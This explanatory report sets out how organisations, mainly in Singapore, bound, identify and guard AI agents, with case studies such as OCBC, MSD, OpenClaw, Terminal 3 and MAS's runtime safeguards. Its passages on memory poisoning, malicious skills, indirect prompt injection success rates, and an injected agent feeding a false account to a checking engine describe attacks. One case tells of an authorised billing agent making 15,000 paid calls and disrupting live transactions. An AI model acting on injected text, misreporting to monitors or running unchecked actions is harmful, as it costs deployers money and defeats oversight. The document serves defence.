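It is usually best to start by limiting the agent's account. The shop could give the agent its own login at the payment company that only lets it issue refunds of up to $100. But the payment company may not offer such a login. *AC4A* (2026) describes an alternative in which software intercepts each web page and puts dark boxes over the parts the agent may not use. On a game's website, an agent with read permission could see past games, but the delete buttons stayed covered until it also had write permission. The developers have applied the method to Outlook Calendar and Expedia. Somebody first has to map the elements of each site to permissions, and a redesign could presumably break the mapping.

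A trial by Google and three Singapore agencies shows why a list of permitted websites is useful. According to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), computer-use agents spent about four months from August 2025 checking government websites, testing chatbots for safety and helping with applications for social assistance. IMDA reports that testers had a malicious chatbot tell the agent to open arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. A list enforced by software would have blocked those visits regardless of what the chatbot told the agent.

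### OCBC's drafting agents

The Singapore bank OCBC limited its agents mainly by restricting their autonomy. Its private banking arm, Bank of Singapore, must check where wealthy customers' money came from to guard against money laundering. The agents read tax submissions, company reports, property papers and dividend statements, then draft a source-of-wealth memo. In IMDA's account, each agent has a narrow task, such as extraction, drafting or checking. Agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They have no authority to make decisions, and people review both the assessment of the documents and the final memo.

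Bank of Singapore (2025) reported that the time needed to write a report fell from 10 days to one hour. An agent can evidently save a lot of work without making any decisions. It is less clear how well the human review works. Relationship managers used to read hundreds of pages themselves, which would be hard to do in an hour, so they probably now rely on the agent's selection. If the draft leaves out a suspicious company, the reviewer may have no reason to look for it. The bank says accuracy has improved but gives no error rates.

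OCBC (2026) has since described the same tool as an agent that "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on self-started actions. Both descriptions could be true if the workflow starts the agent and the agent then chooses among smaller tasks, but the limit would then be looser than IMDA's account suggests.

### MSD's levels and boundaries

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses agents for work such as producing clinical trial protocols and reviewing documents. It sorts them into five levels of agency by what they can do, what data they can access and how closely people oversee them. As IMDA describes it, agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those at the middle levels go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels require a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where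 appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels. It was building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and planned to have it in place before enabling those levels.

The tiers save reviewers' time, but they depend on classifying agents correctly. An agent that gains a new tool after its review may belong in a higher tier.

MSD also restricts agents built into other companies' software, which by default can act only within the vendor's own platform. The vendor will have tested the agent there, but may not have tested it on every other system MSD runs. This restriction is inconvenient, because an agent in a document system could not book a meeting in another vendor's calendar. Agents can also still make mistakes inside the platform. IMDA gives no results for either measure.

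### OpenClaw

OCBC and MSD began with restrictions, whereas OpenClaw starts with broad access that its deployer has to cut back. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform released in November 2025, acts as a personal assistant through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can compile research, draft emails, answer customers and debug code. It spread quickly because it was easy to use and came with access to local files, a long-term memory and add-ons called skills, which contain instructions for particular jobs.

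IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), dated 14 May, draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It sets out five concerns:

- Immaturity. OpenClaw began as a hobby project written with AI, without extensive security testing. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical.
- Access. By default, the agent has all the privileges of the user who installed it and can read stored credentials. In a shared Slack channel, it may obey anyone who posts.
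- Exposure of data. The agent may send messages, files and emails to the outside company that supplies its model without the user realising.
- Third-party skills. Security researchers found 341 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as YouTube downloaders and stole data from Apple users.
- Memory poisoning. An attacker can plant instructions that survive a restart. One might tell the agent to gather all the data for a financial report in one place, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they leak the data.

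IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, but it wants users to take on the risk deliberately rather than because they overlooked the default settings.

Under the first dimension, assessing and bounding risks, IMDA advises against using the open-source version of OpenClaw in critical systems, for financial transactions or with sensitive data. It says deployers should use several agents with narrow roles, such as one for scheduling and one for coding. Each agent should have access only to the files and applications it needs, and none should have administrator rights. OpenClaw should run on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance. Basic containers, which isolate programs but share the core of the operating system, may not be enough, because an attacker can break out of them.

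To keep humans accountable, IMDA suggests letting agents do low-risk work on their own but requiring human approval before they make payments, delete critical data, run code in live systems or send messages on the organisation's behalf. Where possible, software outside the model should enforce this requirement.

IMDA advises keeping the off switch, the logs and the rules on outgoing connections in a separate system that the agent cannot modify. Outgoing traffic should pass through a proxy, an intermediary that controls which services the agent can contact. The proxy can also insert real credentials into requests, so that the agent handles only placeholders. Deployers should choose skills whose code or publisher they can check. Before release, they should test the limits by attempting forbidden actions. They might also ask the agent to clean up a folder and see whether it waits for approval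 before deleting anything.

After release, deployers should install updates promptly, watch for odd behaviour and avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for long. They should also move the logs, because by default OpenClaw keeps them in a folder that the computer clears at every restart. If an attacker compromises the agent, deployers should rebuild its environment from a clean copy instead of just restarting it.

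For the fourth dimension, end-user responsibility, IMDA recommends training or clear guidance on what the agent can access and do, and on which actions need a person's approval.

OpenClaw has changed since May. Version 2.0 came out in August, as Pogorelec reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). It has a new sandbox for untrusted code, but users have to switch it on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), so IMDA's warning about default settings still applies. In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had found 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and that the project had fixed all those it could act on. One lesson of the audit was that revoking a permission must also apply to tasks already under way, or an agent may carry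 on for a while after someone has tried to stop it.

### Whether limited agents are worth using

A deployer may object that limits like these remove the reason for using an agent, since one with four tools and a fixed procedure may do little that ordinary software could not. This objection is very weak against removing tools that the task never needs. It is stronger against SOPs, and strongest for personal assistants, since few people would want OpenClaw to ask permission before opening each file.

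Many organisations nevertheless find limited agents worth running. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used structured workflows instead of open-ended planning. In the paper's survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than 10 steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. These organisations presumably chose tasks that suit tight limits, so the figures are weak evidence about other tasks.

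Deployers can also loosen limits as evidence accumulates. IMDA reports that GovTech first barred its coding agents from MCP servers and later began to allow approved ones. OCBC has moved beyond drafting memos from uploaded documents to a newer platform, HELIOS, which gathers information about prospective customers and maps their connections before a relationship manager approaches them. People still make the decisions.

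An agent working under a limit produces little evidence about what it would do without the limit. The refund agent's record on claims below $100 may not show how well it would handle a $2,000 claim. To find out, the shop could have the agent recommend a decision on each of the 100 larger requests a month while an employee decides independently. If the agent makes no mistakes in three months, or 300 requests, the shop can be 95% confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%, provided future requests resemble past ones. That would mean at most about one mistake a month, costing up to $2,000, compared with eight hours of staff time saved.

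Even that test would reveal little about fraud, because nobody has much reason to try to trick the agent out of $2,000 while it can pay only $100. Serious attempts would probably begin after the shop raised the cap.

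## Agent identity and delegated authority

Software can enforce limits on an agent only if it can tell which agent is making a request. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. When an employee of the invented kitchenware shop logs in to the payment company's website, her password authenticates her, and her account settings authorise her to pay refunds of up to $500. If a refund later looks wrong, her manager can find her name in the records and ask her about it.

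IMDA wants agents to have their own identities because of the problems that arise when an agent uses a person's login. If a shop's refund agent used an employee's login, for example, the records would show the employee's name beside every refund, whether the employee or the agent paid it. The agent would also have all the employee's permissions, and the shop couldn't block the agent's access without blocking the employee's too.

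### Why existing systems fit agents badly

IMDA sees gaps in both checks. Authorisation systems usually give each user a fixed set of permissions, which works well enough for people because their jobs seldom change. An agent may read a stranger's web page and then pay a supplier, so it needs narrower permissions that change with the task, context and level of risk.

Authentication systems are usually designed for one person per login. But an agent may act for several people with different rights, and it may create sub-agents to share the work. If a research agent starts five sub-agents and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents. If they all use one employee's login, someone investigating a deleted file would know only that the employee or one of the agents had deleted it.

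Companies are adapting existing identity systems for agents. Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud offer agent versions of the identity services that companies use for staff, and MCP now supports OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. Because this work is unfinished, IMDA presents its recommendations as interim.

### The interim recommendations

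Under the framework, each agent should have a unique identity, and version 1.5 adds that others should be able to verify it cryptographically. In a typical scheme, the agent's software signs requests with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A fraudster without the secret key could claim to be a company's refund agent but could not produce that agent's signature.

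Someone must also be accountable for the agent. In January, IMDA wrote only that deployers "may need" to link an agent's identity to a person, a department or another agent that supervises it. Version 1.5 says they should. A supervising agent cannot be accountable, so the deployer should make sure the chain of supervisors ends with a person or a department.

Both versions recommend recording the capacity in which an agent acts. The refund agent might pay $80 under the shop's general policy, or because a named employee told it to refund that order. If the payment was a mistake, the shop would review the policy in the first case and speak to the employee in the second.

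Version 1.5 adds a central catalogue to address agent sprawl. IMDA recommends that one system issue every agent's identity and track its permissions, so that the organisation knows which agents it has, can spot anomalies and can remove identities it no longer needs. Issuing identities centrally works better than asking departments to fill in a list, because an unregistered agent has no credentials to log in with. The catalogue still misses an agent that an employee runs under her own login.

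Version 1.5 also adds that permissions should normally be scoped (limited to particular actions and data), valid only for a set time or session, and non-transferable. They should follow least privilege by default, with a defined way to request more. An expiry time limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. Suppose the shop gives its agent a credential that lasts a year. A thief with accomplices among the customers could use it to pay them $3,000 a day, the shop's daily cap, until someone noticed. If the credential instead covered one order for ten minutes, the thief could pay out at most $100. However, the system that issues short-lived credentials must always be running, because the agent can do nothing without a new one.

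The ban on transfers seems to conflict with the use of sub-agents, which must get their permissions from somewhere. A workable reading is that an agent may not hand over its own credential but may ask the central system to issue a narrower one to the sub-agent. The log would then show whether the agent or the sub-agent acted.

### What a user can delegate

Both versions contain a rule of thumb: a user should not be able to give an agent more permissions than the user has. Least privilege adds a second limit, the needs of the task. If U is the set of the user's permissions, T the set that the task needs and A the set that the agent receives, the two rules together are:

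A ⊆ U ∩ T

In words, every permission the agent has must lie in the overlap between the user's permissions and the task's needs. Suppose the shop's employee sets up an agent to help her with refunds:

| Permission | Employee has it (U) | Task needs it (T) | Agent may have it (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay refunds | Up to $500 | Up to $100 | Up to $100 |
| Edit product pages | Yes | No | No |
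| See the payment company's fraud warnings | No | Yes | No |

In the last row, the agent would do better work if it could see the fraud warnings, but the employee cannot grant access she lacks. Someone who has that access must approve it for the agent, and IMDA wants the organisation to record such delegations.

The same rule applies to a sub-agent. If S is the sub-agent's set of permissions, A is the main agent's, and T′ is what the sub-agent's part of the task needs, then S ⊆ A ∩ T′. A sub-agent that only drafts emails might be allowed to look up one order and do nothing else. Since S lies within A, and A lies within the employee's rights U, no sub-agent further down the chain can exceed those rights. But this guarantee fails if a sub-agent also has its own login. A reporting agent with access to the whole customer database could fetch records for the refund agent that neither the refund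 agent nor the employee is allowed to see.

The rule constrains the person who grants the authority, who may not be the person talking to the agent. IMDA also allows agents to have permissions based on their role. For example, a customer who cannot issue herself a refund may get one by messaging a shop's agent that can. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks a permission can get the program to use its own on their behalf.

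The formula is harder to apply to an agent that serves two people. For example, an HR manager who can open 400 files might share an AI office assistant with a sales manager who can open 300, including 100 that both can open. If the agent may use only those 100 files, it is of little use to either manager. If it may use any file that at least one of them can open, it has 600, and the sales manager can ask it about 300 HR files that he is not allowed to read.

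An agent that serves several people usually applies the access rights of whoever is asking. It must then also keep a separate memory for each person, or it may tell the sales manager what it read earlier for the HR manager. If the two managers jointly ask it to compare the hiring budget with the sales forecast, the answer would reveal to each something from the other's files, so someone with authority over the data has to decide what they may share.

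### Terminal 3's payroll agent

IMDA's most detailed example of delegated authority comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells technology for processing private data. Its own payroll agent calculates gross and net salaries and government-mandated contributions, checks expense claims and account details, and pays staff. Each month's payroll goes through four steps.

Before the cycle begins, the human resources director issues a signed credential valid only for that cycle. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, and the rules and limits for expenses. It also caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a buffer.

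The company keeps identity numbers, salaries and bank details inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that other software cannot read. The agent works with reference codes that mean nothing by themselves, and with general reasons for any problem the system flags. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection cannot make it reveal salaries, because the agent never has access to them.

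Any action the agent proposes goes through the same sealed environment, which checks it against the credential. The hardware blocks any action outside the credential's terms, whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker misled it.

Finally, the system records every step, including blocked actions, in a log that nobody can alter without detection.

This design follows several of the interim recommendations. A named person grants narrow authority for a limited time, and software outside the model enforces it. The design suits payroll because the director can state most of the limits in advance. But the ceiling alone is a loose check. With base salaries totalling $500,000 and a 5% buffer, it would stop a $5 million transfer but not $20,000 of wrongly approved expenses. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will enforce that rate. IMDA says the separation of data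 eliminates the risk of a leak from the agent's context, which is plausible as long as the hardware is sound and the reference codes reveal nothing. IMDA reports no error rates or number of blocked actions, and Terminal 3 has an interest in showing that its technology works.

### The proposal for a national registry

An internal catalogue does not help outsiders. If an agent writes to the kitchenware shop claiming to act for a customer and asks for her refund to go to a different card, the shop cannot check whether she sent the agent.

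Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's Parliament, raised this problem on 4 November 2026 in an adjournment motion, a short debate at the end of a sitting. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), she argued that people can no longer treat agents as machines that humans operate, because agents act on humans' behalf and need to be identifiable and accountable. She proposed a registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and what someone has authorised it to do.

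Tin also has a business interest in the subject. In April, Blockhead (2026) identified her as co-president of MetaComp, a Singapore company that had just launched a "Know Your Agent" framework for financial institutions. She pointed out that employers revoke people's access when they leave, but an agent's permissions do not expire automatically when it finishes a transaction. That is a good argument for putting expiry dates on agents' permissions, which a company can do without a national registry.

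Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, supported the aims of the proposal but did not commit to it. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), she said that confidence in agents depends on knowing which agent it is, what it may do, and who answers for it. She added that agents cannot answer for the people they act for. The government would work with industry, build on emerging standards, and assess whether it eventually needs common infrastructure such as a registry. She also wanted to avoid "walled gardens", in which agents can prove their identity only within one company's platform.

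There is a reasonable case for waiting. A registry could easily list an agent's owner, but mandates would be harder to keep current because they change quickly. If the customer authorised her agent to claim one refund this afternoon, the registry would need to record that by the time the agent contacted the shop. Agents from abroad would be missing unless other countries' registries were compatible. Lau noted that China, the United States and Estonia are also exploring trusted identities for agents. The risk is that payment companies and platforms build the walled gardens in the meantime.

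GovTech is already developing a smaller, internal registry to help public agencies track the agents they deploy and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne. It is much like the central catalogue in version 1.5, and is easier to set up than a national registry because the government can require its own agencies to use it.

### Using domain names to identify agents

IMDA is also working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to explore whether the Domain Name System (DNS) could identify agents across platforms. Computers use DNS to find the numerical address behind a website's name. It already works worldwide, and domain owners can publish extra records in it.

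Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes several competing designs. In one, from the Groundmark project, the agent signs its request and the recipient checks the signature using the agent's public key, which is stored in a DNS record. A security extension to DNS protects the record against forgery, and a separate identity service vouches for the operator's details. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, has proposed new record types that would list an agent's capabilities and how to connect to it. Identity Digital's proposal would keep an accountable party traceable even after an agent's key or the domain's owner changes.

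None of these is a common standard yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, held a special session on the subject in July, but by September it had not formed a working group. GoDaddy backs another design, the Agent Name Service. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, welcomed it on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*.

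Many of the proposals come from companies that sell or manage domain names and so have a commercial interest in their adoption, as CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, GoDaddy's chief strategy officer, Sine (2026), presents the internet's existing naming system as the blueprint. It may well be, since a new system would take years to spread as widely. But a valid record proves only that whoever controls the domain vouches for the agent. A fraudster can buy a name that resembles a real shop's and publish valid records under it. The records also don't prove that a customer gave the agent permission, which would take a separate signed mandate.

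### Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime

In finance, money sent by mistake may be gone within seconds, so the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has worked with financial institutions and technology companies on a design that checks each action as well as the agent's identity. They published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the design's four components. In a hypothetical example, a bank's agent preparing to pay a supplier $50,000 submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

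The identity component first checks the agent against its entry in a registry. If the agent is not registered, the payment does not proceed. The system then retrieves the relevant rules from a controls repository, which holds the bank's policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and any mandate from the customer. For example, a rule might cap payments at $100,000 or require the supplier to be on an approved list.

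A "disposition engine" applies these rules and decides whether to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring. The decision depends on whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. If the supplier changed its bank account yesterday, the engine might escalate the payment even though it is below the cap. An audit log records each decision and its reasons, and nobody can edit earlier entries unnoticed.

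Fintech News Singapore reports that a bank can either build its agents to produce the record or put a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their requests. The gateway is probably the easier option for an agent from an outside supplier. The white paper's use cases involve Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and others. The design does not bind these companies because it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

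The engine's decision depends on the accuracy of the record it receives. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection could make it submit a false but consistent account of what it has done. The white paper acknowledges this, as *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) points out. Boksic recommends comparing the agent's account with an independent record of its traffic. His employer sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound. For example, the bank could check its own systems to confirm that the agent looked up the supplier.

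### What a valid identity leaves open

Identity shows which agent acted and on whose authority, but not whether the action was right. If a customer lies convincingly about a cracked bowl, a shop's agent may refund her $100. The agent's signature is genuine, its mandate covers the payment, and the catalogue names the employee responsible. The shop can answer all three of Lau's questions well, but it has still lost $100. The records help afterwards because the shop can use them to find every other refund the agent paid on similar evidence.

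If the shop replaces an agent's model or rewrites its instructions, the agent may behave quite differently while keeping the name and key that people learned to trust. The catalogue would be more useful if it recorded the model and instruction versions alongside the identity.

Authorised agents can cause large losses without any deception. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial services company had given an agent permission to read and change its billing databases to correct errors in the accounts. When the agent's tool for repairing a corrupted entry failed, the agent kept trying. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

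A spending limit would have stopped the agent. Its requests cost about $3.30 each and it made at least 250 a minute on average, so a $500 limit would have halted it after about 150 requests, in well under a minute. A better identity system would not have stopped it, because no attacker was involved and the agent had permission to be there.

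## System rules, model-based checks and prompts as guardrails

The spending limit that would have stopped the billing agent is a system-level control because software outside the model enforces it. Adding "stop if costs get high" to the agent's instructions would instead have been a prompt-layer control, which works only if the model follows it. As with limits on an agent's tools, IMDA prefers system-level controls, especially for riskier actions.

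The invented kitchenware shop could put its $100 refund cap in the model's instructions or in the payment tool. If it writes "never refund more than $100" in the instructions, the model will usually comply. But it may misread a price, stop following the rule in a long exchange, or accept a customer's claim that a manager has approved an exception. If the payment tool enforces the cap, the model can still request a $2,000 refund, but the tool will reject it.

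Software enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. If the tool checks only single payments, the agent can refund a $2,000 order in 20 payments of $100, so the tool should also add up earlier refunds on the same order. A programmer can find that gap by reading a few lines of code, but nobody can inspect a model that way to confirm that it will always obey a written instruction. IMDA also prefers system-level controls because they can be the same for everyone, whereas users tend to define prompt-layer safeguards inconsistently.

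### Harms that fixed rules cannot define

Some harms are too varied for a fixed rule to catch. For example, a shop may not want its agent to send insulting emails, but a list of banned words would miss most insults and block some harmless messages. A second model could instead read each draft and judge its tone. IMDA accepts that such model-based safeguards can be the most effective for risks like harmful content.

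These checks make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the shop uses a model to screen incoming messages for prompt injection, and 10 of the month's 1,000 messages are attacks. If the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, it will flag nine or ten attacks and about 20 honest customers. The chance that at least one attack gets through in a month is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

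A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also delay more honest customers. Khoo and colleagues point out that a filter trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones, so the 95% may not last.

Version 1.5 also recommends runtime controls, which monitor the agent and intervene while it works, since settings fixed at the design stage may not catch every risk. One example is a rate limit. At the shop, a limit of ten refunds an hour would seldom delay anyone and would quickly stop an agent stuck in a loop, but a patient fraudster could stay below it. Another is input validation, in which software checks data before anything acts on it. The payment tool might confirm that the order exists and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. This would catch an order number the model made up, but not a false claim about a real order.

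### Sample controls by component

IMDA lists sample controls for four parts of an agent system. Each addresses a particular failure, and each can fail in its own way:

| Control | Failure it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning:** prompt the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions | The plan drifts from the request | The model repeats its original misunderstanding |
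| Prompt the agent to summarise the task and ask for clarification | The agent misreads what the user wants | The agent does not notice the ambiguity, or the user approves the summary unread |
| Log the plan and reasoning for the user to check | Nobody can see why the agent acted | Nobody reads the log, or the stated reasons are not the real ones |
| **Tools:** require strict input formats | The agent sends malformed requests, such as a word in place of an amount | A correctly formatted request pays the wrong customer |
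| Withhold write access to sensitive databases unless strictly required | The agent corrupts or deletes records | The agent can still read and leak them |
| Let the user take over to type passwords | Secrets end up in the agent's context or memory | The agent misuses the account after the login |
| **Protocols:** use standard ones where possible, as for payments | Home-made connections contain errors | The deployer sets up the standard protocol badly |
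| Allow only approved MCP servers | A malicious server steals data | An approved server changes, or passes on harmful text |
| Run code in a sandbox | Faulty or malicious code damages other systems | The sandbox has a network connection through which data can leak |
| **Several agents:** use structured messages instead of free text | One agent's text acts as an instruction to another | A text field inside the message carries the instruction |
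| Limit shared memory | False or sensitive information spreads | An agent lacks a fact it needs |

Two of the three planning controls are prompts, and the third only produces a record. Although IMDA prefers system-level controls, there may be no better option here, since a fixed rule can rarely detect whether a plan matches what someone meant. If a customer writes "the second bowl was the same, so same again please", she may want another refund or another bowl, and the agent can find out by sending one clarifying question. The planning prompts are therefore useful against honest misunderstandings. They protect much less against an attacker, because text that can change the agent's plan may also change its review of the plan.

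IMDA suggests using the MCP connection as a governance layer. An MCP server sits between the agent and the company's systems, so the deployer can filter sensitive data and log every request there. The shop's server could remove phone numbers from each order before the agent sees it, and the same filter would apply to any agent the shop connects later. The filter doesn't help if an agent can reach the order database another way, such as through a browser. The server's log may also hold a lot of customer data, so the shop has to protect that too.

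### Cyber Sierra's two reflection checks

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore-based company that builds agents for security and compliance work, uses a stricter form of self-review. Its product TracyAI fills in due diligence questionnaires, which often contain hundreds of repetitive questions on topics such as data protection and access controls. IMDA reports that TracyAI cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a large financial institution in Hong Kong.

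After TracyAI drafts an answer, two checks give it feedback. In the first, a language model checks whether the answer addresses the question, whether the justification matches the evidence that TracyAI retrieved, and whether the answer contains unsupported claims. The second calculates scores for similarity, faithfulness to the source and relevance. TracyAI then revises the answer. If the answer does not pass both checks within three attempts, the software ends the run.

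The fixed stopping rule matters because an agent that could retry forever would probably get a bad answer through eventually. Suppose each check wrongly passes one bad answer in ten. With one check, an agent that gave a bad answer on each of three attempts would have a 27% chance of getting one through (1 − 0.9^3). With two independent checks, both would pass the same bad answer only 1% of the time, and the chance over three attempts would fall to about 3%.

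But the checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because both rely on the retrieved evidence. If TracyAI accurately quotes an expired security policy, the answer may pass both checks as relevant and faithful. Cyber Sierra ran into this problem early in development, when the knowledge base contained several versions of the same document and an old questionnaire that relied on expired ones. The team organised the sources into a graph and labelled them with details such as version, expiry date, location and topic, instead of telling the agent to be careful. Software now uses those labels to select only current, relevant documents.

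This is a good example of replacing a prompt with a system-level control, although the control works only if someone enters the right expiry date. IMDA reports no error rate for the finished product, so it is hard to know how many wrong answers still pass.

### GovTech's list of controls

For a fuller list, IMDA refers deployers to GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (Khoo et al.). Its risk register links each risk to recommended controls at three levels. Organisations must adopt cardinal controls (Level 0), should adopt or meaningfully adapt standard controls (Level 1), and should consider best-practice controls (Level 2) for high-risk systems.

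A team looks up the risks that apply to its agent, scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and concentrates on those that reach the organisation's thresholds. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical research agent that searches the web. Of the 38 risks in the draft register that apply to it, ten reach the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls. Of the 48 risks that apply to a hypothetical coding agent, 25 reach the thresholds, partly because its owner sets a lower one for likelihood.

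The register suggests three controls against prompt injection through malicious websites, one of the research agent's risks. A guardrail tries to detect attacks in what the agent reads. A filter cleans web content before it enters the prompt. The agent also gets its search results through a service that returns structured data, instead of copying whole web pages. This reduces the amount of untrusted text that reaches the model, so it helps even when an attack isn't recognised.

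The thresholds keep the work manageable, but they can exclude rare but severe risks. If the research agent's owner scored a risk 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, the risk would fall below the likelihood threshold and need no explicit mitigation. An organisation could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the approach empirically.

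### How well models resist prompt injection

Prompt injection is a severe test of prompt-layer controls because the model receives the attacker's text and the deployer's rules in the same form. An attack can be direct, typed to the agent by the attacker, or indirect, planted in something the agent will read, such as a web page. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. With a selected set of the attacks, the success rate came close to 100% for most models within ten tries.

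A later competition focused on indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

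Participants could see the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, which real attackers seldom can, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates understate what a persistent attacker can do. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would be about 99%. The lower result suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and fails against others fairly easily.

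Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood every attack in 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 further improved resistance to indirect attacks. In OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6, covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the most capable version, Sol, still failed far more often on indirect attacks (3.77%) than on direct ones (about 0.05%).

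The model is only part of the defence in some of these products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* concerns Opus 4.8. The gap between the 31 percent figure and the protected product's matters to a company that builds its own browser agent on the same model, because its agent may not get the same safeguards. VentureBeat also found that Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3 and OpenAI only a single score for GPT-5.5, so deployers could not compare the suppliers on equal terms.

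Written rules may also help. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses an agent that ran on Opus 4.6 and had plain-language rules against revealing credentials or running code in response to anything in an email. It withstood about 6,000 public attempts to extract a secret. The experiment doesn't show how much the rules helped, because it didn't test an agent without them, and Willison credits the laboratories' training. If future attacks resemble past ones, no failures in 6,000 attempts would put the failure rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the refund agent. But attackers have every reason to try something new. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

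Other evidence also counts against treating a score of zero as final. Dziemian and colleagues note that attacks adapted to a particular defence have beaten defences previously reported to have stopped every attack. The security company PromptArmor uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, in its own benchmark. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its tasks are closer to office work than many short tests are.

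For the shop, this evidence supports using a good model and clear instructions so that fewer attacks succeed, and keeping the $100 cap in software because some attacks may still succeed.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A different approach assumes that some attacks will fool a model and arranges the system so that the fooled model can do little. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers introduced in 2025. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to summarise this week's complaints about late parcels and email the summary to the courier company. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the two models that would share the work:

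1. A privileged model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program: fetch the complaints, get a summary, send it to the courier.
2. A quarantined model reads the complaints and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.

If a complaint contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may write an odd summary, but it cannot make the program send another email because the program has no step for one.

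The summary could still contain something the courier should not see, such as a customer's card details. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A policy then allows or denies each tool call based on those labels. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, with comparable task performance.

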